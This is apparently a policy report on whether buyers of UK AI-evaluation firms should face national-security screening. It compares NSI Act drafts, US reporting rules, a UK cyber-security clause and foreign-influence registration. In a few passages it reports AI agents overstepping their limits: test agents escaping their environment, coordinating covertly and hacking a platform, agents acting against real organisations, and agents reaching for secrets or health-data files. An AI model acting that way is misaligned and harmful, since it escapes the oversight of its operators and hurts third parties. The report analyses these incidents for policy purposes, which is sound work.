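Faculty's sale shows how ordinary the conflict of interest can look. City AM's *Accenture bets on British AI talent with Faculty buy* describes the buyer, the consulting group Accenture, as a "Dublin-based US firm". Accenture wants to deepen its skills in both applied AI and AI safety. It earns money by helping clients adopt AI, so it has some interest in models passing their tests. There is no sign that it has interfered with Faculty's findings or means to. Faculty already had a conflict of interest because its testing clients included the developers of the models, and screening the owners of evaluators would not address that.

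### What a country could lose

Ministers have used the NSI Act to keep a capability in the UK. Spacie cites Oxford Nanoscience, whose buyer had to agree in 2025 to maintain manufacture and supply from the UK, and he sees similar concerns in the 2022 decision on Sepura. He describes the underlying worry as the loss of assured British access to something strategically important. Testing of frontier models may well have become strategically important, at least for cyber defence, though no published decision treats it that way.

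An evaluator is harder to protect than a factory because its capacity consists mostly of its staff, the simulated environments they have built and the willingness of developers to send them models. A new owner could deplete that capacity without closing an office, by moving the best people to more profitable work. More than 400 Faculty staff were to join Accenture, and Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, was to become Accenture's chief technology officer while keeping his old job. The deal could give Faculty's safety work more money and reach, or less attention. Ministers could guard against the worse outcome by approving such deals on condition that the buyer keeps a testing team in the UK and continues to serve government customers.

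Powers to screen ownership could not make developers cooperate with evaluators. eWeek reported that in September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI, and that only selected American organisations could use the model. AISI therefore had no chance to find problems in time for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch. An American company's decision reduced British testing capacity, at least for that model, without any acquisition taking place.

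Ownership may matter more, however, as developers become choosier about which evaluators they trust. A developer that shares an unreleased model with a British firm will want to know that a rival or a hostile state cannot quietly take the firm over. Compulsory screening offers some reassurance, and might help British evaluators keep their access to such models. The benefit is speculative, because a developer can also write a contract that ends access if the evaluator is sold.

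Friendly buyers are harder for ministers to judge. An American owner might bring a British evaluator closer to the American developers whose models it needs to test. But it would also deepen a dependence on US technology that, as Spacie notes, has worried politicians more since President Trump's re-election. The existing regime does examine allied and domestic buyers. In 2025–26, buyers with UK links were involved in 52% of call-ins, those with Chinese links in 30% and those with US links in 23%. These figures overlap because a deal can have buyers from several countries. Ministers can also consider a series of purchases together. If only a handful of British companies test frontier models, one buyer could acquire most of them in a few deals that each seem harmless alone.

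### How the case fares on each kind of testing

The case for screening is strongest for evaluators that test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. They may have models without filters, test materials that would help an attacker, and findings that few others can check. The case is weaker if the model is already public. A hostile buyer would have little need to buy a student group that tests a model anyone can download, because the buyer could repeat the group's work for the price of the computing.

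Safety and security testing is too varied for a single answer on whether to screen owners. A specialist who breaks through the protections of an unreleased model has knowledge that both criminals and states would want. A bank employee who finds that the bank's chatbot reveals customers' details has also found an unrepaired flaw, but it affects one system, and the bank can probably fix it within days. The case for screening is weaker still for a firm that audits recruitment software for bias. A corrupted audit could deprive people of jobs, which is a serious wrong but a matter for equality law, and a foreign government would gain almost nothing from owning the auditor.

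There is almost no case for screening the owners of companies that test AI in their own ordinary products. Nobody would buy a furniture chain to learn how often its chatbot wrongly promises refunds. The chain's test results don't matter to national-security officials, and the country would lose nothing it relies on if the chain closed its testing team. The government has largely accepted this by promising to exclude routine deployment testing.

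Disinformation assessment is the hardest of the named subjects to justify including. Researchers in this field often test publicly available chatbots in order to publish the results, and anyone can find out whether a chatbot will write a false story about an election by asking it to. The fear of a corrupted verdict is stronger here, since a state that runs disinformation campaigns might like to own a firm that governments consult about them. But if that firm played down the risk from a public model, other researchers could run the same test and expose the error.

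The case for screening ownership does apply to a few disinformation evaluators. A firm that tests software for detecting fake videos learns which fakes the software misses, and a hostile owner could use that knowledge the same week. Another might measure how well an unreleased model changes people's political opinions, with results that nobody outside could check. The draft's capability clause might not cover either firm, since misleading voters does not obviously endanger them. Supporters of the disinformation clause could reasonably defend it for firms like these, though not for most of the others it covers.

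## The case for a narrower duty, or none

Some critics of the draft AI schedule accepted that the buyer of an evaluator should have to notify, but wanted Condition B to cover only sensitive testing. This narrower condition would still cover firms whose business is testing frontier models. Others objected to the schedule as a whole and mentioned testing only briefly or not at all. At least one proposal for rewriting the whole schedule would exclude almost every evaluator, although the organisation behind it gave no sign of wanting that.

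### Limiting Condition B to sensitive testing

*National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations*, the government's March 2026 reply, does not name the respondents who suggested narrowing Condition B. They gave two examples of work that should stay in scope, testing of frontier models and testing sold as a service, which would cover quite different organisations.

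Limiting the duty to frontier models fits the security argument well, because testers of unreleased models have the most sensitive access and produce the findings that are hardest to check. But the law would have to define which models count, and "one of the most capable models of its time" is too vague for a buyer who risks prosecution by guessing wrong. Some respondents recommended that the schedule use computing-power thresholds, which would at least give buyers a number. However, an outside evaluator may not know how much computing went into a model, and developers do not always publish the figure. The limit would also leave out tests of specialised systems, such as models that design proteins, which can be dangerous without being general-purpose.

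Limiting the duty to testing sold as a service would make it much easier to apply, since the target's invoices would show in most cases whether it was covered. The limit would exclude companies that only check their own chatbots. But the duty would still cover an auditor of recruitment software, whose ownership hardly matters to national security, and would miss a charity that tests unreleased models for free, which might know as much as any commercial tester.

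Only one of the responses that organisations have published mentions Condition B by name. In *NSI Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations 2021* (2025), ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, welcomed the draft's treatment of consumer AI and asked for something similar in Condition B. Read literally, its request would exclude evaluators whose work is on systems "not available to consumers", which would exempt testers of unreleased frontier models but not testers of public chatbots. ICAEW almost certainly meant the reverse, because it compared its request with Condition A, under which work on consumer systems can fall outside the rule.

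The reversed version is attractive because it would exempt most academic work on chatbots and false information, where the case for screening is weak. It would still cover a firm that tests a public model with the filters switched off, if the drafters treated the unfiltered model as a separate system. ICAEW also suggested an exemption for off-the-shelf products supplied to businesses. If that applied to testing, a firm could check a new AI tool before installing it without falling under the schedule.

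### Objections to the whole schedule

The harshest published criticism is the law firm Irwin Mitchell's *Response to the Consultation on the National Security and Investment (NSI) Regime* (2025). It calls the AI wording "unworkable", arguing that virtually any business activity involving AI could require a filing, including "basic configuration or routine testing". It adds that as more companies adopt AI, buyers might have to notify almost every deal that gives them control. This overstates the reach of Condition A, which excludes companies that use consumer AI without changing it, but is close to the truth for Condition B, which has no such exception.

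Irwin Mitchell also suggested asking whether a target's products are subject to export controls, instead of relying on broad descriptions of a sector. The firm had commonplace materials and components in mind, and the test would work unevenly for evaluators. Instructions for making a chemical weapon may well be controlled, while a list of ways round a chatbot's safeguards may not be. The firm's other proposals were a fast track for deals that clearly pose no risk and an "investor passport", which would clear trusted UK-based buyers in advance. A passport would suit a pension fund's repeated investments in software better than the purchase of a sensitive evaluator, because a reputable British buyer can still have poor information security.

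The trade association for private capital, BVCA (2025), has about 600 member firms, which invest in young companies of the kind that many evaluators are. It wanted the government to adopt a short list from a US rule on American investment abroad. The list covers only the development of AI systems of three kinds:

- systems designed for military, government-intelligence or mass-surveillance use
- systems intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a computer system) or the control of robots
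- systems trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, or more than 10^24 if the training data are mainly biological sequences such as DNA.

An investor could check a target against this list in an afternoon. A bank's loan-assessment tool would normally fall outside it, and the lower threshold for biology would cover some specialised models that a limit to frontier models would miss. But the list covers only development, so the BVCA's first choice would abolish Condition B. The buyer of an evaluator that measures a frontier model's hacking ability would have no duty to notify unless the evaluator also built or modified systems of its own. The BVCA gave no reason for leaving evaluators out and may not have considered them. Ministers could include evaluators by applying the list to the systems they test as well as to those a developer builds, but evaluators would then need to know how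 much computing the tested systems had used.

If ministers kept the draft, the association wanted them to exclude routine troubleshooting, system upgrades and the more routine kinds of testing, such as quality control on a new product bought from another company. That would leave a duty on specialist evaluators.

The BVCA's best evidence concerns the rules already in force. Some of its members have had to notify deals involving AI diagnostic tools for bone marrow imaging, heart imaging and sepsis detection, yet officials have rejected as out of scope notifications about AI for monitoring and managing dementia and Parkinson's disease. The BVCA does not name the companies, so the cases may have differed legally. A likely explanation is that the 2021 schedule covers AI used to identify or track "objects, people or events". Software that finds abnormal cells in a scan identifies objects, and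 the onset of sepsis is arguably an event. But software that monitors a patient's tremor seems to track something too, and it is hard to see what any of these tools has to do with national security.

The examples also count against the BVCA's own remedy. Officials reached these results under a schedule that already lists purposes, so a list produces consistent decisions only if each purpose is narrow and clear. The July 2025 draft would treat the companies alike by a cruder method, because all of them presumably create AI systems and so would meet Condition A. A laboratory that regularly checked the sepsis tool for missed cases would meet Condition B, because a missed case is a failure that causes harm.

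Other critics concentrated on the size of deals. The law firm Reed Smith, in *Key outcomes of the government's response*, repeats its objection that the regime has no minimum threshold to keep small transactions out. TheCityUK, which did not comment on testing, proposed exempting targets with a turnover below £5 million, or purchases below that price, in less sensitive sectors. This exemption might not cover a tiny laboratory with privileged access to models, if ministers classed its work as sensitive. TheCityUK also suggested that buyers in lower-risk deals could notify after completion, which would save weeks on a harmless purchase. If the target were a sensitive evaluator, though, the new owner could read its files on the first day, and a later order could not undo that disclosure.

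None of these organisations argued outright that buyers of evaluators should have no duty, but there is a reasonable argument for it. Ministers could still call in the purchase of an evaluator if Condition B were dropped, so the government would lose only its guarantee of hearing about a deal before completion. That guarantee matters little for a well-publicised sale such as Faculty's. But the press might never report a 30% stake in a ten-person laboratory, and the investor might have seen whatever it wanted by the time officials found out. The argument for having no duty is therefore convincing only where an evaluator's knowledge is harmless.

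### Who did not publish a response

Of the 41 responses, 36 came through the government's online portal. Law firms sent 39% of those 36, and businesses in the sensitive sectors sent 28%. Higher-education institutions and trade bodies each sent 8%, or about three responses. The published breakdown has no category for evaluators, charities or AI safety groups, although some may be among the remaining sixth.

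The technology trade body techUK planned an event to collect members' views for a formal response (*Insights into the consultation on the NSI Act Notifiable Acquisition Regulations (NARs)*), and the CBI, the employers' organisation, invited comments (*Share views on the proposed National Security and Investment (NSI) Act reforms*), but neither appears to have published a response. No public response seems to exist from the Law Society, the City of London Law Society, Universities UK, the Russell Group of research universities or any AI safety organisation. Some of these organisations may have responded privately.

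The consultation supports only limited conclusions. Lawyers and investors explained in detail how the wording would lead to unnecessary filings, but nobody explained in public what evaluators hold that a hostile buyer might want, how they raise money, or whether screening would make developers more willing to share models with them.

### The difficulty of defining misinformation

None of the published responses objects that the July 2025 consultation paper leaves disinformation and misinformation undefined. Big Brother Watch, a civil-liberties group, makes the general objection in its *Submission to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee’s Inquiry* (2024), which predates the draft and concerns social media, not investment.

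Big Brother Watch notes that the government has a working definition of disinformation, which requires both an intention to deceive and a motive, either to cause harm or to make a political, personal or financial gain. The group still calls both disinformation and misinformation "expansive, and highly subjective" terms. A United Nations special rapporteur on freedom of expression similarly described the concept as open to abuse and intrinsically political. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, found that people apply the word misinformation to claims they merely disagree with, some of them true. Official and corporate judgments also change. In March 2020 Facebook banned adverts for face masks under its policy on false claims about Covid-19, a ban that contradicted later public-health messages.

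Legislators can sometimes avoid the problem. Section 179 of the Online Safety Act 2023 makes it an offence to send a message the sender knows to be false, intending to cause non-trivial psychological or physical harm to a likely audience, without a reasonable excuse. A court applying it has to decide what the sender knew and intended, and does not need a general theory of misinformation. This method would be hard to use in Condition B, because misinformation by definition involves no intention to deceive and a court could not cross-examine a chatbot about what it knew.

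The objection has less force against Condition B than against rules on what people may publish. Big Brother Watch fears that someone in authority will decide what is true and suppress the rest. It cites *Salov v. Ukraine*, a 2005 judgment in which the European Court of Human Rights held that the right to free expression does not bar people from passing on information strongly suspected to be untrue. Condition B does not stop anyone from publishing or require a buyer to decide which claims are true. If a company measures how often chatbots repeat claims it regards as false, its tests relate to misinformation even if the company is wrong about some of the claims.

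The definition of misinformation is hard to apply in borderline cases. Suppose a company tests whether chatbots give correct train times, or whether they describe a disputed tax policy fairly. Some people would call a bad answer misinformation, while others would call the wrong train time a mistake and the tax answer an opinion. The buyer of the tests would have to decide whether they count, and would probably file to be safe. The drafters could avoid most of this uncertainty by naming the specific danger. A clause about tests of how well an AI system could support a hostile state's influence campaign would not need a general definition of falsehood.

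### Could screening affect people who study misinformation?

Most researchers would notice no difference. Running a test, publishing a paper or accepting a grant that gives the funder no control does not trigger the duty. Russell Group's *NSI Act 2021 Discussion Note with BEIS* (2022), which the universities' export-control staff wrote after talks with the business department, explains that creating a spin-out company does not trigger the rules, though acquiring control of one can. A university could therefore set up a company to test chatbots for disinformation without notifying the government. Under the July 2025 draft, an outside investor who later took a 30% stake would have to notify.

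Research contracts could also attract more official attention. The UK Government's *National Security and Investment Act guidance for the higher education* lists databases, software and algorithms among the assets the Act can cover. It adds that agreements likely to create such assets may also interest officials, particularly if they relate to the listed sectors. A foreign sponsor might pay for a study of political falsehoods in chatbots and take a licence over the resulting database of test questions. The sponsor would have no duty to notify, but naming disinformation testing in the regulations would tie the contract more closely to a listed activity. A cautious university might therefore notify voluntarily, delaying the project.

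Screening could also affect researchers' independence. People who study misinformation sometimes criticise the government, and ministers who decide whether an investment may proceed have some power over their critics' finances. Ministers already have that power through call-in, and they may use it only to protect national security. Condition B would make its use routine, since every investor would need ministers' approval before gaining control of such a company. No published response gives an example of screening harming a misinformation researcher, and the risk looks small.

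### What the government promised in March 2026

AI drew 25 responses, slightly more than semiconductors and critical suppliers to government, which drew 23 each. Officials attributed the complaint that the AI schedule was still too wide only to "some respondents", but the minister, Darren Jones, attributed such complaints to "many stakeholders" in *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, his written statement to Parliament on the same day. A parliamentary sub-committee on economic security had apparently also raised the AI definition with him, according to a summary of his letter to its members in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister* (2026).

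In its March 2026 reply, the government promised to exclude routine deployment testing, routine business use of non-consumer AI, the use of AI systems licensed from other companies, and certain changes that firms make to AI systems as part of routine deployment. It also promised to reconsider the rest of Condition B, but it did not say whether it accepted the proposals to limit the condition to frontier models or to testing sold as a service, and it did not respond to the request for computing thresholds. It did set firm limits elsewhere. The new water schedule will have a minimum size for some smaller suppliers, and the rule on repairing submarine cables will cover only companies that operate a repair vessel.

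An outside evaluator often accesses a developer's model under a licence, so in ordinary English it uses a licensed third-party AI system. If the promised exclusion covers all such use, it might exempt the firms that Condition B is meant to cover. The drafters can prevent this by limiting the exclusion to Condition A, or by stating that it does not apply to specialist testing. It is also unclear what will happen to the disinformation clause, since the reply does not mention disinformation in its discussion of AI.

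Irwin Mitchell's *National Security and Investment Regime (NSI) Reforms* (2026) welcomes the AI changes but predicts that the reforms as a whole will increase the proportion of deals that buyers must notify. The firm is also sceptical of the promise of better guidance, because guidance is not binding and the regulations override it where they conflict. It adds that existing guidance mostly explains what is in scope, with little on what is not. An official assurance that student groups evaluating AI are out of scope, for example, would therefore give a buyer little protection if the regulations still covered them.

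The exact wording therefore matters, and evaluators may have little chance to influence it. Officials showed water companies a draft of their schedule after the consultation closed, but the reply contains no such offer to evaluators. Once ministers lay the regulations, Parliament can in practice approve or reject them but not amend them. Ministers have also promised an updated impact assessment, which might include the first official estimate of how many evaluators the duty would affect.

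### What would change for the five targets

If ministers keep their promises, the furniture chain would benefit most clearly. Its weekly checks on a rented chatbot are routine deployment testing, so the chain's buyer would no longer have to notify. That could change if the chain trained the chatbot further on its own customer records, because the government has promised to exclude only "certain modifications" and has not said which.

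The firm that tests frontier models for their developers would almost certainly stay in scope. Both limits that respondents suggested would include it, and its work is the obvious example of testing that bears directly on national security. The fact-checking company tests no AI, so the draft never covered it and still would not. If it began a regular survey of chatbots, its position would depend on whether the disinformation clause is kept.

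The bias auditor is harder to classify. The promised exclusion may not cover it, since it sells testing to employers and does not deploy its own product. A rule based on national-security relevance should leave it out, but a rule covering all technical testing sold as a service would include it. Officials have not indicated which they prefer.

It is unclear whether the university spin-out that builds benchmarks is covered, because officials have not said whether writing a test counts as carrying one out, and "direct read across to national security" is not yet a legal definition. The new wording will probably treat clear cases, such as tests involving viruses or Welsh translation, as the draft did. If the benchmark measures general programming skill, the spin-out's buyer will have to wait for the text to know whether the duty applies.

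## Reporting duties placed on AI developers

It is reasonable to doubt that evaluators can pose a national-security risk, although most respondents to the consultation assumed they can and argued about which ones do. A developer trains the model, stores its weights (the numbers that make it work, which a thief could copy to run the model elsewhere), sets its safeguards and decides when to release it. An outside evaluator usually has temporary access that the developer can switch off. If the danger comes from the model, a government should monitor its developer, and the sale of a testing firm hardly matters.

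Events in 2026 weakened that view but did not quite refute it. In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to communicate through a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages and files over several days before about 700 of them carried out the attack. OpenAI was testing its own models, but in AISI's hacking exercise the same month, an outside evaluator was running other companies' models when agents acted against real people and organisations. A test can therefore create a danger that would not otherwise exist. Neither accident had anything to do with who owned the tester, so both are better arguments for rules on running tests than for rules on buying testing firms.

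Governments have mostly sought test results from developers, who hold their own results and usually those of any specialists they hire. Only a few companies train frontier models, and the computing power they need makes them fairly easy to identify. An outside evaluator may have signed a confidentiality agreement and may see only a small part of the developer's work.

### The US reporting rules of 2023 and 2024

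Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, told the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intention to do so. Roughly, this meant a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could do things posing a serious risk to security, either as built or after easy modification. The order's examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, powerful hacking, and evading human control. The reporting rules relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence and demand information from companies.

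Companies had to report their training plans, who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected those weights. They also had to report how their models performed in red-team tests, which are deliberate attempts to find flaws and harmful abilities, and what they had done in response. Until the government issued guidance on these tests, the order itself listed the subjects to cover: biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. This list overlaps heavily with the subjects of Condition B.

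The order did not require anyone to run tests, so a developer that tested less had less to report. It also put no duty on outside evaluators, whose findings could reach the government only through the developer. The interim wording covered only testing "that the company has conducted". It was debatable whether that included work by a hired specialist, but it clearly excluded the findings of a university group that had tested a public model on its own initiative.

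The duty applied provisionally to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second also had to report it, if its machines were connected by fast enough networking. A cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second would reach the main training threshold in about 11.6 days at full speed, or about five weeks at a more realistic third of that speed.

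A reporting threshold based on training compute is easy to apply, but it does not measure how dangerous a model is. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations and better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. A model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train today would take 5 × 10^25 in two years, and its developer would no longer have to report it, although it would be just as capable.

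In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed quarterly reporting in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). US companies and individuals would have had to notify the bureau if they were training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planned to within six months. The same would have applied to large clusters. A developer planning in January to start such a training run in May would therefore have had to report it before the run began.

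The bureau would then have sent questions about training, security and red-team results, with 30 days to answer and seven days for any follow-up. A company that reported once and then stopped would have had to confirm for each of the next seven quarters that it had nothing to declare. The bureau estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. A ten-person evaluator would have been far below them, but its buyer could still have to notify under Condition B.

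The government gathered some information before the proposal. In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the Defense Production Act to make developers report safety-test results, and the bureau later ran a pilot survey. Such answers are generally confidential under the Act, so outsiders cannot tell whether developers reported anything they were not already publishing.

Some critics argued that Congress had passed the Act to secure supplies of goods, not to supervise software. The department could reply that it had long used the same powers to survey industries important to defence. No court settled the question, because President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 and the bureau never finalised its proposal. No general federal reporting duty appears to have replaced them. In September 2025 California enacted a law requiring the largest developers to report serious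 safety incidents to the state and to disclose how far outside evaluators had taken part in their risk assessments.

### The White House accord and a proposal to register evaluators

The Trump administration relies mainly on voluntary commitments, such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies and the president signed on 29 September 2026. The name is misleading, because the administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI. An executive order of the same day told federal agencies to adopt the term without changing the legal definition (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026).

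On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the companies are supposed to have hired their auditors. The commitments are voluntary, so missing the deadline does not break the law.

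An auditor of internal controls might check only that a company ran its planned tests and that senior staff read the results, without using the model. If the auditor repeats some of the tests, however, it becomes an evaluator and needs similar access. The accord could therefore increase the number of private firms that know a developer's weaknesses, which would strengthen the argument for screening their buyers. Condition B, as drafted, would apply to any such firm that did its testing in the UK.

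Anthropic has lobbied for a federal law that would put duties directly on evaluators, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, which draws on reporting by Politico. An independent evaluator registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine the developer and its models. The evaluator would have to warn the department within 72 hours of finding a risk that a bioweapon, an AI-enabled cyberattack or a developer's loss of control over its AI could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The department would then take the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to halt the model's release.

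Of these schemes, only this one would require the evaluator itself to report to the government. One weakness is that the developer could pay the evaluator, as long as the payment did not affect the evaluator's independence. An evaluator whose report could halt a client's product within days has a reason to hesitate before reporting. The evaluator's owner could add to the pressure, and a department that depended on the evaluator's warnings would presumably want to know who the owner was. Anthropic has its own interest in the design, because no other federal agency could order a developer to stop releasing a model.

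### The UK clause of October 2026

In Britain, ministers moved towards powers over developers only after the July incidents. On 23 September the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told the chair of the Commons business committee only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 12 October, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament that the government could not rely solely on developers to assess the risks of their own technology. He said AISI, which has more than 100 technical specialists, had shown why independent scrutiny matters. He also promised to consider changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services such as energy, health and water.

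In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo, UK policy lead at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said the plans contained no new regulatory power and no obligation on AI developers. She added that any duty to report incidents might fall only on the "victims", meaning the operators of essential services.

The government tabled an amendment a week later, on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as helping the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry will follow. The amendment came late in the Bill's passage. UK Parliament's list of bill papers, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, shows that the Commons passed the Bill on 16 June and that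 a Lords committee was examining it in early September.

Published accounts differ on how much power the clause gives. The broadest reading comes from Elle Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), an opinion piece opposing the clause. On this reading, ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require them to test their models, and penalise those that refuse. Smith's argument relies on the Bill's rules for "critical suppliers". If an energy company uses a model, or a product built on one, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier and so fall under the Bill.

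In *Cyber security*, Jack Miller objects that the clause does too little. His company, HelmGuard, monitors AI agents, so he has a commercial reason to want more monitoring. He says the clause lets the government gather information when "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident. He gives the example of a HelmGuard agent that tried to fetch secrets from the company's live systems before its defences stopped it. Because the attempt caused no incident, reporting it would be voluntary under the Bill. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would capture, the minister said he might have to write to her.

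The two accounts may be compatible if ministers can act only after an incident and can then demand inspection or testing. The official purpose fits that narrower reading, as does a remark by the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, in early December, after the head of MI6 suggested that developers must allow independent testing. Asked whether the law could be changed to force this, Reynolds warned that Britain might lose access to frontier models, according to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. He is unlikely to have answered that way if he thought the clause already gave ministers a general power to demand tests.

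Smith shares his worry about access and cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the US, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. These figures show that Britain has access to lose, but they don't measure the effect of a clause that was not yet law. Anthropic bypassed AISI in September, but by October the institute was again receiving major American models before release, according to ITPro. That access depends on the developers' goodwill. Lord Tarassenko proposed three amendments to the Bill on statutory powers for the institute. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, took a softer approach in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a statement from 10 Downing Street around the start of December. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

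MPs debated the amended Bill in November. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control* still called it "upcoming" around 1 December, and there was no report by then that it had become law. Once it does, secondary legislation will still have to settle how far the duties on developers go. The published accounts do not mention outside evaluators. If a tester's runaway agent attacked a hospital, officials would want to question the tester, but it is unclear whether the clause would let them compel an answer.

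### Reporting on models and screening owners

Other governments have also placed reporting duties on developers or proposed to do so. In November 2026 Australian ministers proposed a regulator that could require frontier companies to allow independent evaluation of their models and quickly disclose rogue behaviour, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. The proposal came after an OpenAI agent accessed files linked to an old Medicare data portal. The European Union's AI Act, which is a product-safety law rather than a national-security measure, requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks when a general-purpose model reaches the threshold for "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has reached it if training used more than 10^25 operations.

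| Measure | Who must act | What sets off the duty | What reaches the state | Is the outside evaluator affected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition B (draft) | Buyer of an evaluator | Gaining control | Details of the deal, the buyer and the evaluator's ownership | Yes, as the target of the deal |
| US order and 2024 proposal (both ended) | Developers; owners of large clusters | Passing, or planning to pass, a computing threshold | Training plans, security measures and test results | No |
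| UK clause (not yet law) | AI companies, including foreign ones on Smith's reading | Probably an incident involving an AI agent | Causes of the incident, perhaps test results | Unclear |
| White House accord | Companies that signed | A voluntary promise | Nothing that the accord can compel | Only if hired as an auditor |
| Anthropic's proposal | Registered evaluators | Risk of a disaster above the casualty or damage limit | A warning within 72 hours | Yes, it must register and report |
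| Australian proposal | Frontier companies operating in Australia | Doing business there; rogue behaviour | Reports of incidents | Gains access to models |

A single finding can be reportable under one approach and not the other. If a small British firm tested an unreleased American model and found that it could guide a beginner through growing a dangerous virus, the developer would probably have had to include the result in its answers to the bureau under the 2024 US proposal. Condition B would require no filing, because nobody is buying the firm. If a foreign investor offered to take 30% of the firm two months later, Condition B would require ministers to be notified before the investor gained control, but officials would have learned nothing about the investor under the US proposal.

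A reporting duty on developers could improve the screening of evaluators' owners but could not replace it. The duty would tell the government what a model can do, but would not stop an evaluator's new owner from learning the same thing. Officials judging the sale of an evaluator would want to know which models it had tested, how much of the developer's protection had been switched off, and whether the developer had since repaired the flaws. The parties may not volunteer all of this, and the evaluator may not know whether the flaws still exist. If developers already reported to the government, the answers would be on file. Otherwise, British officials would have to ask AISI or use an information notice after the review period had started.

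A government that wanted regular reports of what evaluators find would learn little from filings under Condition B. It would have to ask evaluators directly, as under Anthropic's proposal, or get the findings from developers.

Geography may explain why a British government would name evaluators when an American one did not. The companies that train the most capable general-purpose models are mostly American or Chinese, and Google DeepMind, though based in London, belongs to an American group. Reynolds described the risk as having "no one to regulate". British evaluators work in the UK, and the NSI Act can already block their sale without any developer's cooperation. Ministers can therefore screen the owners of a testing firm in London far more easily than they can get test results from a developer in San Francisco, even though the developer usually knows more.

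## Foreign-influence registration and other countries' screening rules

Condition B is easier to justify if no other British law already deals with foreign states that want to use evaluators, and if other countries have a similar rule. Britain has a register of work that people do for foreign governments, and some evaluators would have to join it, but it concerns those governments' instructions, while Condition B concerns ownership. Investment rules in the Netherlands, the EU and the United States can cover AI companies, and two of the American rules mention testing, but their drafters don't seem to have had AI evaluators in mind.

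### The UK register of foreign influence

The Foreign Influence Registration Scheme took effect on 1 July 2025 under Part 4 of the *National Security Act 2023*. People and organisations that agree to do certain work in the UK at a foreign state's direction must register the arrangement with the Home Office. The scheme has two tiers: one covers political work, and the other covers almost any work on behalf of states that ministers have specified.

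The political influence tier applies to every foreign government except Ireland's. The work must involve communicating with politicians or senior officials, communicating with the public, or distributing money, goods or services in the UK. One of its purposes must be to influence an election or referendum, a government decision, a political party's proceedings, or a member of one of the UK's legislatures. Public communications do not count if it is reasonably clear that they come from the foreign government.

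The enhanced tier applies to foreign powers, and bodies they control, that ministers have named in regulations. At the scheme's launch these were Russia and Iran, according to the Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists' *Have you registered with the Foreign Influence Registration Scheme (FIRS)?* (2025). The Act does not mention AI or evaluation, but this tier covers "all activities", political or not, unless ministers narrow the list. If an Iranian ministry told a British laboratory to test how well chatbots write malicious software, or only how often they mistranslate Persian, the laboratory would have to register.

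In both tiers, the person or organisation that made the arrangement with the foreign state must register it. Under the political tier, they must do so within 28 days, counting the day of the agreement, and may start work in the meantime. Under the enhanced tier, they must register within 10 days and before starting work. One registration covers the whole arrangement, however many meetings or reports it involves, but the registrant must report any material change within 14 days.

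The maximum prison sentence is two years under the political tier and five under the enhanced tier. Failing to register a political arrangement is a crime only if the person knows it is the kind of arrangement the law covers. Under the enhanced tier, it is also a crime if they should reasonably have known. Employees and subcontractors can also commit an offence by working under an unregistered arrangement, but they have a defence if they took all reasonably practicable steps to check and reasonably believed somebody had registered it.

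Registration is not a request for permission, unlike notification under the NSI Act. According to the Home Office's *Guidance on the Foreign Influence Registration Scheme* (2025), it is complete once the form is submitted, with no need to wait for a reply. Some of the details then appear on a public register. Filings under the NSI Act go only to the government, and the public normally learns of a case only if ministers make a final order or the parties announce the deal.

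The political tier exempts diplomatic staff, lawyers providing legal services to foreign governments, recognised news publishers, and arrangements to which a UK Crown body is a party. It also exempts sovereign wealth funds and public pension funds that lobby in connection with their UK investments. A state fund that wanted to buy a British evaluator would therefore not have to register before pressing ministers to approve the deal, though it would still have to notify them of the purchase if the compulsory regime covered it. There is no exemption for universities, charities or research institutes.

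Officials who believe that an arrangement needs registering can demand relevant information from any party to it except the foreign government. Part 4 protects legally privileged material and confidential journalism but has no equivalent protection for research. A laboratory that had tested an unreleased model under an enhanced-tier arrangement might therefore have to hand over its results, even if it had promised the developer to keep them secret.

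### An institute that briefs MPs

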